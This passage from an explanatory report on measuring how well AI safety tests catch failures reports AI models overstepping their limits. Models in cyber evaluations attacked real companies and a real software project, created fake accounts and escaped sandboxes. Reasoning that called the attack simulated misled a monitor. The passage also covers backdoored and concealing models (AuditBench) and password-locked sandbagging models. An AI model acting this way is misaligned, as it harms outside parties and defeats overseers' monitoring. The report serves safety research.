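The result is therefore consistent with a detection rate as low as 47 percent. For example, suppose the first stage keeps 90 percent of incidents and Claude recognises 90 percent of those. The search would then miss 19 percent of incidents but still find all four known ones 43 percent of the time. Counting the seven runs separately would raise the lower bound from 47 to 65 percent, but four of them attacked the same company in similar ways, so they are not independent cases.

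The known incidents may also have been easier to find than others. Anthropic had already studied them before it ran the larger search. An incident whose transcript contained no sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage, however good Claude was at recognising incidents.

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. Applied to the July scan and the larger search, the calculation is:

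estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = (3 × 4) / 3 = 4

This suggests that no incidents are left to find, but the formula assumes that the two searches miss incidents independently. If half of all incidents were undetectable by either search, the true total would be eight, and the formula would still give four. Even if the searches were independent, an estimate from so few cases would be very uncertain.

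Anthropic found milder problems in a separate review of recent internal evaluations. Models had used sandbox misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

### How Anthropic revised its account of the cause

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The models had been told that they were offline, and they repeatedly wrote that the systems they attacked were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault, because it showed biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue) and recklessness (a willingness to cause harm to finish a task). Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

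The main evidence came from replays, in which researchers restarted a model partway through its recorded run, sometimes after changing what it had seen, and checked whether it acted differently. They also showed each output from Mythos 5's run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded this in its reasoning after only about 1 percent of its actions.

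Evidence that the target was real had little effect on what Mythos 5 did. In replays from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, such evidence increased how often it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent of runs, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without that evidence. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route, but in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

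Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise. Making the company look more real did not change its behaviour. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model interacted with the real site from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and most of those interactions only read data. A direct instruction from the operator cut the share to zero. A clear statement of scope in the original prompt might have been enough to prevent this incident.

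The replays also weakened a reassuring part of the July account. The internal model, the newest of the three in that account, had stopped when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic cited as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. It might have stopped later in other replays, but the original result came from a single trial and was probably lucky.

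These findings have weaknesses. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to grade the replies and could not check every grade by hand. Replays also start partway through a recorded run, so a model may continue harmful behaviour already in the transcript. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates.

Both explanations can be true. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened in a properly isolated environment. Isolation would fully fix a configuration problem, but a reckless model may cause harm in other settings too. Anthropic considers such harm unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

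### Replaying the incidents against safeguards

The evaluations ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's public products. To find out what those safeguards would have done, Anthropic ran several of them on transcripts of the first three incidents. It also tested the live monitors it had built after discovering the incidents. These monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but Anthropic had designed them to catch sandbox escapes of this kind, so the result is weaker evidence than success on new cases would be.

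| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber classifiers from released models | over 40 percent of turns flagged | over 40 percent of turns flagged | over 40 percent of turns flagged |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66 percent of actions blocked | 55 percent of actions blocked | 7 percent of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor that reads the chain of thought | about 1 percent of actions flagged | about 50 percent of attack actions flagged | incident flagged |

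The cyber classifiers would have stopped all three runs almost immediately, because the instructions described an attack. Anthropic therefore also scored the models' actions without the instructions, and the table shows those scores. Many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the internet, so the classifiers were detecting hacking in general, including hacking that the exercise permitted. Anthropic cannot use the classifiers in cyber evaluations because they would stop nearly every run.

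Auto mode is a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that lets the model act without asking for approval at each step. A classifier checks proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic judges that auto mode would have prevented harm in the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents. It mostly failed on the internal model's run, which looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise, something the classifier's instructions allowed.

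The effect of a 7 percent block rate depends on what happens after a block. Auto mode denies only that action and lets the model try something else. It asks the user what to do after three denials in a row, which would rarely happen at that rate. If a block ended the session instead, and each attack action had an independent 7 percent chance of being blocked, the attack would have a 97 percent chance of ending within 50 actions.

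The offline monitor, a language model, would probably have missed the most serious incident. Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated, and so the attack as harmless. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 percent of the actions, up from about 1 percent.

Always hiding the reasoning from the monitor would cause it to miss other incidents. It flagged the internal model's incident only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it would probably have caught both incidents. The large transcript search also relied on Claude in its second stage. Claude recognised the Mythos 5 incident there, but a model's confident claim that everything was simulated might have caused Claude to miss a case that nobody knew about.

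### Recreating the incidents in simulation

Replaying a transcript shows how a safeguard or model responds to one sequence of events. To measure how often models would behave this way from the start, Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Another model acted as the auditor and created the environment during each run. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model, for example, faked an identity, planted malicious software or broke into an outsider's system.

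Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, two later models. If each model had 150 runs, the gap between Mythos 5 and the later models is far too large to be chance, but the two-point difference between the later models could easily be chance.

Anthropic warns that the absolute rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the auditor actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often real users create similar conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model had also written that the environment was fake, or at least that the people in it were. In this case it was right, and some of the simulated people's messages may have revealed this, because a language model had written them.

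In other Anthropic simulations, where tasks could be solved only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on a later Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of them, and Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent. A developer with only the first result might have concluded that Mythos 5.1 had stopped leaving sandboxes.

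The newer Mythos 5.2 did so in only 3.1 percent of the scenarios, but it also expressed suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Why auditing before release gave no warning

Anthropic audits each model's behaviour before release and had already seen milder forms of both problems. Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer's processes to search for user credentials, and another model had talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation. But Anthropic had not tracked biased reasoning closely or measured it across training runs.

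The audits also lacked the conditions that produced the incidents. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. The incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic is only now adapting its audits to cover runs of thousands of turns. Length may matter because a model seems to become less likely to stop the longer it continues. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when researchers reminded it of the permitted scope immediately before a harmful step, but only 40 percent of the time when they gave the same reminder three turns earlier.

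The audits did pick up a possible warning when Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained the first on a few tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for giving up. The second, trained without those tasks, did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the tasks was a mistake.

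A difference within the normal variation does not show that two versions are equally safe, because the test may be too small to detect that one is worse. Evaluators would need about 3,800 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 2 percent rate of bad behaviour from a 3 percent rate, even if retraining a version always produced the same model.

Anthropic has since added misconfigured exercises and other recreations of the incidents to its pre-release tests. These additions cover the failures Anthropic knows about, and it expects that other gaps remain.

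### METR's independent investigation

So far, nearly all the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge its models. In September it announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four. METR gets access to the transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

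METR does not appear to have published its findings by the start of December 2026. Two other METR publications from the autumn are easy to mistake for them. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's August Risk Report. A November 5 report covered how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

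METR could usefully examine how the test environments came to be connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the main problem is the supply chain for evaluations, because the same outside company was behind breaches at three AI developers. An audit of one developer's models would not reveal a fault that its competitors share through a common supplier.

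### AISI's incident, in which internet access was intended

AISI had a similar incident in late July 2026, just after Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations, but AISI had connected its tests to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the technical report, which found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of two hacking challenges between July 25 and 28.

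According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 11 to 35 percent. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused and that AISI found no real-world harm.

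AISI wanted the connection open, so checking for an open connection would not have prevented this incident. The test lacked limits on what the models could do with the connection and live monitoring of whether they respected those limits. AISI published its report on August 4, a week after the activity ended, whereas Anthropic's January incident stayed hidden for about seven months. AISI also searched around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

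AISI's incident also bears on the dispute over what caused Anthropic's. In Anthropic's tests, the false statement that Claude was offline gave it some reason to think the systems it found were simulated. AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told them to avoid using it. Mythos 5 still attacked outsiders, so the false statement is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Anthropic's incident. However, the tasks were different, and AISI was initially unsure when the agents had understood that their actions were real.

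AISI and Anthropic both later replayed the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. AISI gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The edit did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

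That result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one blunt line stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package by the original route. The position of the warning may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had seen, while AISI's warning was part of a longer summary. The two attacks also differed, so neither result shows that a warning would reliably stop the model elsewhere.

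The researchers disagree somewhat about how much weight to give bad behaviour when a model says it is in a simulation. Anthropic stresses that the model may be right. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its environment was fake, and often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If evaluators discounted every such run, a model could pass a test it should fail by writing that nothing was real.

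## Planting known failures to measure what a test catches

Anthropic's large transcript search found all four of the incidents the company already knew about, which is consistent with a detection rate as low as 47 percent. More known cases would narrow the range, and planting failures can supply them without more real incidents. Someone deliberately puts known faults into a system, and the testers run their normal procedure without knowing where the faults are.

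For the classifier in the running example, an engineer from outside the test team could make 20 copies of the protected assistant. She leaves ten as they are and damages the classifier in the other ten. In one damaged copy it doesn't screen Portuguese, in another it ignores everything after the first 200 words of a reply, and in a third the threshold for blocking is far too high. She numbers the copies at random and gives them to the testers without telling them which are damaged. The testers send their usual 500 requests to each copy and report a pass or a fail. If seven of the ten damaged copies fail, the estimated detection rate is 70 percent. If one of the ten undamaged copies fails, the estimated false alarm rate is 10 percent.

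The test needs sound copies because a team that failed every copy would otherwise get a perfect score. The testers shouldn't know how many copies are damaged, or they may keep looking until they reach that number. The engineer also has to confirm that each fault does what she intended. If the assistant refuses all harmful requests in Portuguese anyway, the gap in the classifier never shows up in its replies, and passing that copy isn't really the testers' mistake. She should plant the faults in copies, not in the public product. A forgotten software flag kept Anthropic's classifiers off for eleven months on its contractors' platforms, and a forgotten planted fault could do the same.

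### Mutation testing and fault injection

Software engineers have long checked their tests this way. In mutation testing, a program makes many slightly altered copies of some code, called mutants. For example, it might change "less than" to "less than or equal to". It then runs the tests on each mutant. The share of mutants that fail at least one test measures how good the tests are. Some mutants behave exactly like the original code, so no test could catch them. Engineers have to remove these, or the tests will look worse than they are.

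A test's score depends heavily on which mutants are kept. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) discards every mutant that a project's existing tests catch and keeps only those that some other test could catch, so the existing tests score zero. This makes the score useful for finding out whether new tests add anything, but unsuitable for judging the existing ones. A developer could do the same before paying for a second test of a classifier. Researchers have also begun to apply mutation testing to AI systems, as in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026).

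Fault injection is a related technique in which engineers disturb a running system, for instance by delaying a signal, and observe how it responds. Unlike mutation testing, which evaluates the tests, it usually evaluates the system itself. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into simulated robots. Its eight types of fault include hiding the target object from the camera, swapping the roles of two objects in the instructions, and making one robot arm let go of a block before the other arm is ready to take it.

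The first experiment had 1,600 runs with an injected fault. Each had a matching control run, in which the injection changed nothing, and an exact repeat. The automated safety checks raised no false alarms in the 1,600 control runs, and all the repeats matched. By the rule of three, the false alarm rate is below about 0.2 percent, although the runs came from only 12 combinations of task and control program, so they were not fully independent.

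All 1,600 faults took effect, but the robot met the intended hazard in only 1,230 runs (77 percent). In the other 370, it failed its task without an observed safety violation. The robot violated a safety requirement in 699 runs, or 44 percent of all runs but 57 percent of those where it met the hazard. Testers who plant faults also have to separate out the ones that had no effect. If they catch 12 of 20 planted faults, but five of the 20 had no effect, the detection rate is 80 percent (12 of 15) instead of 60.

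In a later comparison, Tian and colleagues systematically tested all 74 possible combinations of task, control program and fault type in each of five rounds. Choosing valid faults at random covered only 59 to 63 combinations per round but exposed more distinct kinds of safety failure (39 compared with 27), so a systematic set of planted faults does not always have the most varied effects. In 82 of the 515 valid systematic tests, the robot completed its task while violating a safety requirement, and a test that checked only task completion would have passed all of them.

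### What ten catches out of ten can show

Suppose the testers catch all ten planted faults. The same calculation as for Anthropic's four known incidents gives the highest miss rate, m, that is consistent with this result:

(1 − m)^10 = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

A perfect score on ten faults is therefore consistent with a test that misses a quarter of them. (The rule of three gives 30 percent, because the approximation is poor for small numbers.)

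| Planted faults, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 20 | 14 percent |
| 30 | 10 percent |
| 60 | 5 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |

If the testers catch eight out of ten planted failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 51 percent. Likewise, if they raise no false alarms on ten sound copies, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 26 percent.

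Even so, planting ten faults can be worth the trouble. The example in the first section assumed a detection rate of 60 percent, and a pass lowered the chance of a defect from 10 percent to 4.5 percent. If the developer can instead rely on a detection rate of at least 74 percent, a pass lowers that chance to 2.9 percent or less.

The calculation assumes that the ten faults are independent. If the engineer's ten damaged copies each fail to screen a different language, the testers will probably catch all of them or none, depending on whether they try a language other than English. She has planted one kind of fault ten times, so she learns about as much as she would from planting it once.

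### Estimating how many real faults remain

Planted faults can also help to estimate how many real ones the testers have missed. Suppose an engineer plants 20 faults in a system, and the testers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. They found 75 percent of the planted faults. If they also found 75 percent of the real ones:

real faults in total = 30 / (15/20) = 40

About ten real faults are still undiscovered. This estimate is rough, because catching 15 of 20 planted faults is consistent with a detection rate from 51 to 91 percent, which puts the total number of real faults between 33 and 59.

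The main assumption is that planted and real faults are equally hard to find. Engineers tend to plant faults that they can easily imagine, and testers may easily imagine them too. If the testers caught 75 percent of the planted faults but only 40 percent of the real ones, the 30 real faults they found would be out of 75, not the estimated 40, and 45 would remain undiscovered. The estimate can also be too high. If six of the 30 faults are false alarms, it should be 32. A planted fault can also hide a real one, for example by crashing the system before the real fault has any effect.

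Two independent teams can make a similar estimate without planting anything. Suppose the first team finds 24 faults, the second finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all faults:

faults in total = (24 × 20) / 12 = 40

Together the teams have found 32 different faults, so about eight remain. Ecologists use the same formula to count animals, and the last section applied it to Anthropic's two searches. Unlike planting, this method uses only real faults, so nobody has to guess what real faults look like.

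It does require that finding a fault makes the first team no more or less likely than otherwise to share it with the second. That is rarely true, because some faults are easier for everybody. The same three numbers could come from a system with 80 faults, 20 of them easy and 60 hard:

| | Faults | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 14 | 11.2 |
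| Hard | 60 | 8 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Total | 80 | 24 | 20 | 12 |

The formula still gives 40, half the true number, even though the teams work independently within each group. If the teams instead divide the system between them, they will find few faults in common and the estimate will be too high. Somebody also has to recognise when two reports describe the same fault. If three of the 12 matches go unnoticed, the estimate rises to 53. The method requires that nobody repairs or adds faults between the two searches, which is hard to guarantee for a product that changes every week.

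### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

Researchers can also plant a fault in a language model, by training it to behave badly in a way that an auditor then has to discover. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost every conversation, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses foreign policy.

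The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. The first, transcript distillation, trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained it on 40,000 invented documents in which evaluators observe the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. The trained model then acted as PRISM-4.

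Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an automated red team to elicit confessions and had another model rewrite them as replies that did not reveal the behaviour. They trained one set of models by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the rewritten replies, along with conversations that show the behaviour, so that the models would not lose it. For the other set they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training make 56 models. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of March 2026, KTO reduced confessions on test prompts from about 51 to 2 percent for the models trained on documents, and from about 9 to 1 percent for those trained on conversations. All 56 models still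 showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

The auditor is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It chats with the target, follows up on anything odd, and after writing 25,000 tokens has to name ten possible hidden behaviours. A language model grades the run as a success if any of the ten matches the planted behaviour. The researchers tried 13 configurations of the agent, one with chat alone and 12 with an added tool. They ran each configuration 16 times on every model, for 896 runs per configuration.

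Three of the tools get the target to produce text outside its usual role. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. With user sampling, the target writes what a user might say. With text completion, the target continues raw text that isn't formatted as a chat. Each of these tools also has a scaffolded version, in which another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results to the agent.

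| Configuration | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 percent |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 percent |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 percent |
| Chat only (default) | 35.5 percent |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0 percent |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 percent |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3 percent |

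The other four configurations give the agent information from inside the target or alter the target's activations in another way. The white-box tools, including honesty steering, raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average for models trained on documents and then given the weaker concealment training (SFT). On models given the stronger training (KTO), the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

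The way a behaviour was planted affected the results as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the configurations, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs with document-trained SFT models but in only 22.2 percent with conversation-trained KTO models. On this hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who tested the tools only on the easiest group would have recommended several that don't help on the hardest one.

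The 896 runs per configuration also give less information than 896 independent runs would, because they cover only 14 behaviours, with 64 runs each, and runs on the same behaviour tend to have similar results. If the runs were independent, the margin of error for the 35.5 percent would be about 3 points. If the correlation within each behaviour were 0.3, the design effect would be about 20, and the margin for estimating how the agent would do on new behaviours of the same kind would be about 14 points. Comparisons between tools are more reliable, because every tool was tested on the same models.

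### Why a tool that works alone may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check helped the agent little or not at all. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap, and the run records show several reasons for it.

One problem is that the agent may not use the tool. Agents with plain text completion never tried it in two thirds of their runs. Agents with prefilling often made the target begin with words it would probably have said anyway. The scaffolded versions do better largely because they generate varied inputs that the agent would not have written itself.

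A tool can also distract the agent. Petri's default scenarios are mostly about sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviours. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those that read them used their questions to follow up themes from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They found the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found the model that withholds information to protect animals in 37, down from 60. Honesty steering was worse, because it led targets to confess to faults they didn't have.

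The agent may also see the evidence without understanding it. One model becomes drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this, but agents mistook it for eagerness to please and gave the wrong answer. It is easier to confirm that evidence fits a known behaviour, as in the check without the agent, than to work out the behaviour from the evidence.

A detection rate therefore describes the whole procedure, including the auditor and what the auditor was given. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) examines this for coding agents by giving Petri's auditors different resources, such as a codebase or earlier transcripts of the target, and measuring how much the scores for harmful compliance, cheating and sycophancy change. According to its title, automated auditing can be sensitive to this context. If so, two teams that use the same auditing program on the same model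 could reach different verdicts because one supplied more background material.

### No clean models in AuditBench

All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, and the agent knows there is something to find. The researchers used the original Llama to check that the behaviours had taken hold, but the agent never had to decide whether a model was clean, so the benchmark doesn't measure a false alarm rate. The agent also gets ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. An agent that had the list of 14 behaviours and always guessed the same ten would succeed 71 percent of the time without sending the target a message. The real agent doesn't have the list, but the comparison shows that the 58 percent success rate is not the chance that an auditor would correctly tell a developer what is wrong with a model.

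This makes AuditBench suitable for comparing tools but not for working out how much to trust a clean audit. Clean models would be easy to add. The researchers already have 3,000 ordinary conversations for the fictional PRISM-4, and a model trained only on those could serve as a control, provided the agent was allowed to answer "nothing found".

Sheshadri and colleagues also adjusted the tools on 12 of the 56 models and then included those 12 in the results. One of their two main examples, a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, is among the 12. The agent identified its behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a tool that lists the concepts active inside the target. The other example, a model that favours Anthropic's researchers, is more convincing because the team had not used that behaviour to adjust the tools. The default agent almost never identified this behaviour.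 With scaffolded user sampling, the target generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the SFT models.

The models also had a fault that nobody had planted. After the first round of experiments, the researchers had a language model search 11,060 transcripts for other odd behaviour. In about 20 percent of them, the target model continued past the end of its reply and wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from KTO models, because a bug in the training data meant that 11.2 percent of the KTO examples, on average, gave the model a user's message to imitate. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. In the model with the most affected transcripts, the share of flagged replies fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent, and the remaining ones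 were false positives.

The default agent's success rate was about 37 percent in the March summary and is 35.5 percent in the corrected paper, so the main result changed little. But a side effect like this could easily ruin a test that mixes planted and clean models, because an auditor could identify the planted ones from the bug alone. Clean controls should therefore go through the same kind of training as the planted models, with only the bad behaviour left out.

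### A game with sandbagging models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., December 2025), researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic had a red team prepare five models. Some deliberately underperformed on tests of ability, and the others were clean. A blue team had to find the underperforming models without knowing how many there were. A referee enforced the rules.

The red team trained its two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a much smaller model unless the input contained a password. To prove that it was hiding an ability, each sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one task when given the password. Cedar underperformed on most tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Oak's password was an almost invisible change in formatting, with the description of the available tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

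The three benign models could lose at most five points relative to the models they came from, but the red team could give them strange habits to mislead the blue team. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model performing badly.

In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. In the second it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. These were its estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging:

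| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | sandbags on most tasks | 25 percent | 96 percent |
| Oak | sandbags on hacking tasks | 93 percent | 49 percent |
| Baobab | benign | 92 percent | 92 percent |
| Maple | benign | 91 percent | 49 percent |
| Yew | benign | 95 percent | 95 percent |

The blue team was right about one of the five models in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team may have exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90 percent for a sandbagger and at most 50 percent for a benign model.

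Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. The automated analysis also produced sinister explanations for Baobab's errors, including that its score of 49.9 percent on a science test might be a sign of careful calibration. The team also tried a range of system prompts, including Bible verses, on the theory that only a sandbagger would improve for no good reason, but benign models often improved just as much.

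Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, did better. These probes were used to recognise deception, and they gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tasks. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

The most successful method was to train the model on a single correct solution to one task from the test. A sandbagger already has the ability, so one example can be enough to bring it out. The training raised Cedar's scores to at least the level it reached with its password, and the blue team changed its mind. The team ran out of time before it could try the method on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points. Training on other tasks didn't raise Oak's score on the hacking challenges,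 so the example has to come from the task the model is sandbagging. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't help with either sandbagger.

However, training on one example produced false alarms when the team used it to detect sandbaggers. Baobab improved by ten points on the science test, and the team continued to suspect it. Most of the models reached almost 100 percent at noughts and crosses because the computer opponent always played the same moves, so a model could copy the winning game from the example. Even Oak's 35-point improvement in hacking overstated its hidden ability, because the password raised its score by only 13 points. The rest must have come from something else, such as learning from the example.

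A developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to tell these cases apart. It can train every model on a correct example before the test. If a benign model improves too, the developer has learned what the model can do with slightly more help, which is useful to know. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now. But it requires a correct solution to imitate, which may not exist for open-ended research tasks. It also doesn't tell the developer whether the model was hiding something, and if it was, the developer would have reason to distrust its other test results.

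The game was too small to measure a detection rate. The blue team flagged one of two sandbaggers in each phase, which is consistent with almost any rate. The false alarms are a little more informative. The team flagged all three benign models in the first phase, which would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening if its false alarm rate had been below 37 percent.

A trial game with simpler models shows how much such results depend on what the red team plants. The sandbaggers in that game had learned from instructions to underperform, and the benign models had no misleading habits. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. If a company tested its auditors with faults like those, the auditors would score far better, but the company would learn less about how they would cope with a determined opponent.

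### Newer methods from 2026

Several later studies report better results on AuditBench's models. *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026) adds a small set of parameters to the target model, trained to make it describe its own learned behaviours. It reports that this beats all the black-box and white-box methods in the benchmark when they use the same investigator agent. A model trained to report on itself may memorise the training examples. *WaXup* (November 2026) found that a basic version quickly memorised the 520 models it was trained on. The researchers created more variety by averaging the weights of existing models, and tested the result on the smaller Qwen versions of AuditBench's models. All the targets in both tests have something to report, so neither result shows how often the method would make a clean model report a fault it doesn't have.

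Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, planted five behaviours in a small model, each of which appears only when the system prompt suggests that nobody will review the replies. They also trained a clean control for each planted model. They then tried ten ways of getting the models to reveal these behaviours, five of them based on prefilling. The clean models seemed to reveal the behaviours just as often as the planted ones. Without the controls, an auditor could have taken each of these outputs as evidence of a hidden behaviour.

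Their own method trains the target on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour but updates only a small share of the parameters, usually between 3 and 25 percent. A model that already has the behaviour needs little change to show it everywhere, so it learns faster than a clean model. If the training updates too few parameters, neither model learns anything, and if it updates all of them, both learn equally well. The result is a ratio:

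recovered share = score after training some parameters / score after training all of them

The method separated all five planted models from their controls. It also separated seven of AuditBench's Qwen models from the original Qwen, even though the training examples were related to the hidden behaviours but didn't match them exactly. Kane and colleagues had selected these seven for how clearly they showed the planted behaviour, compared with the original Qwen, before any further training. The engineer in the opening example also has to check that her copies show the planted behaviour before she hands them over.

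The method also applies to behaviours nobody planted. An earlier search had found that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. With 5 percent of the parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for each of two behaviours the search had not found, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs.

An auditor can use this method without knowing what triggers a behaviour, but must already suspect the behaviour and have permission to train the model. The AuditBench comparison used a single clean model for all seven targets, so it can't show how much clean models differ. Auditors would need results from many clean models to set a threshold for raising an alarm. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit, where the auditor would start without a list of suspected behaviours.

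## Whether catching planted failures shows that real ones would be caught

An engineer who plants ten faults and sees the testers catch nine knows that the test works on her faults. The developer needs to know whether it works on faults that nobody planted. The argument from one to the other has three premises:

1. The test catches planted failures.
2. Planted failures resemble real ones in whatever makes them detectable.
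3. The real system doesn't behave differently under the test than it does in use.

If all three hold, the test would catch real failures. The planting exercise supports only the first.

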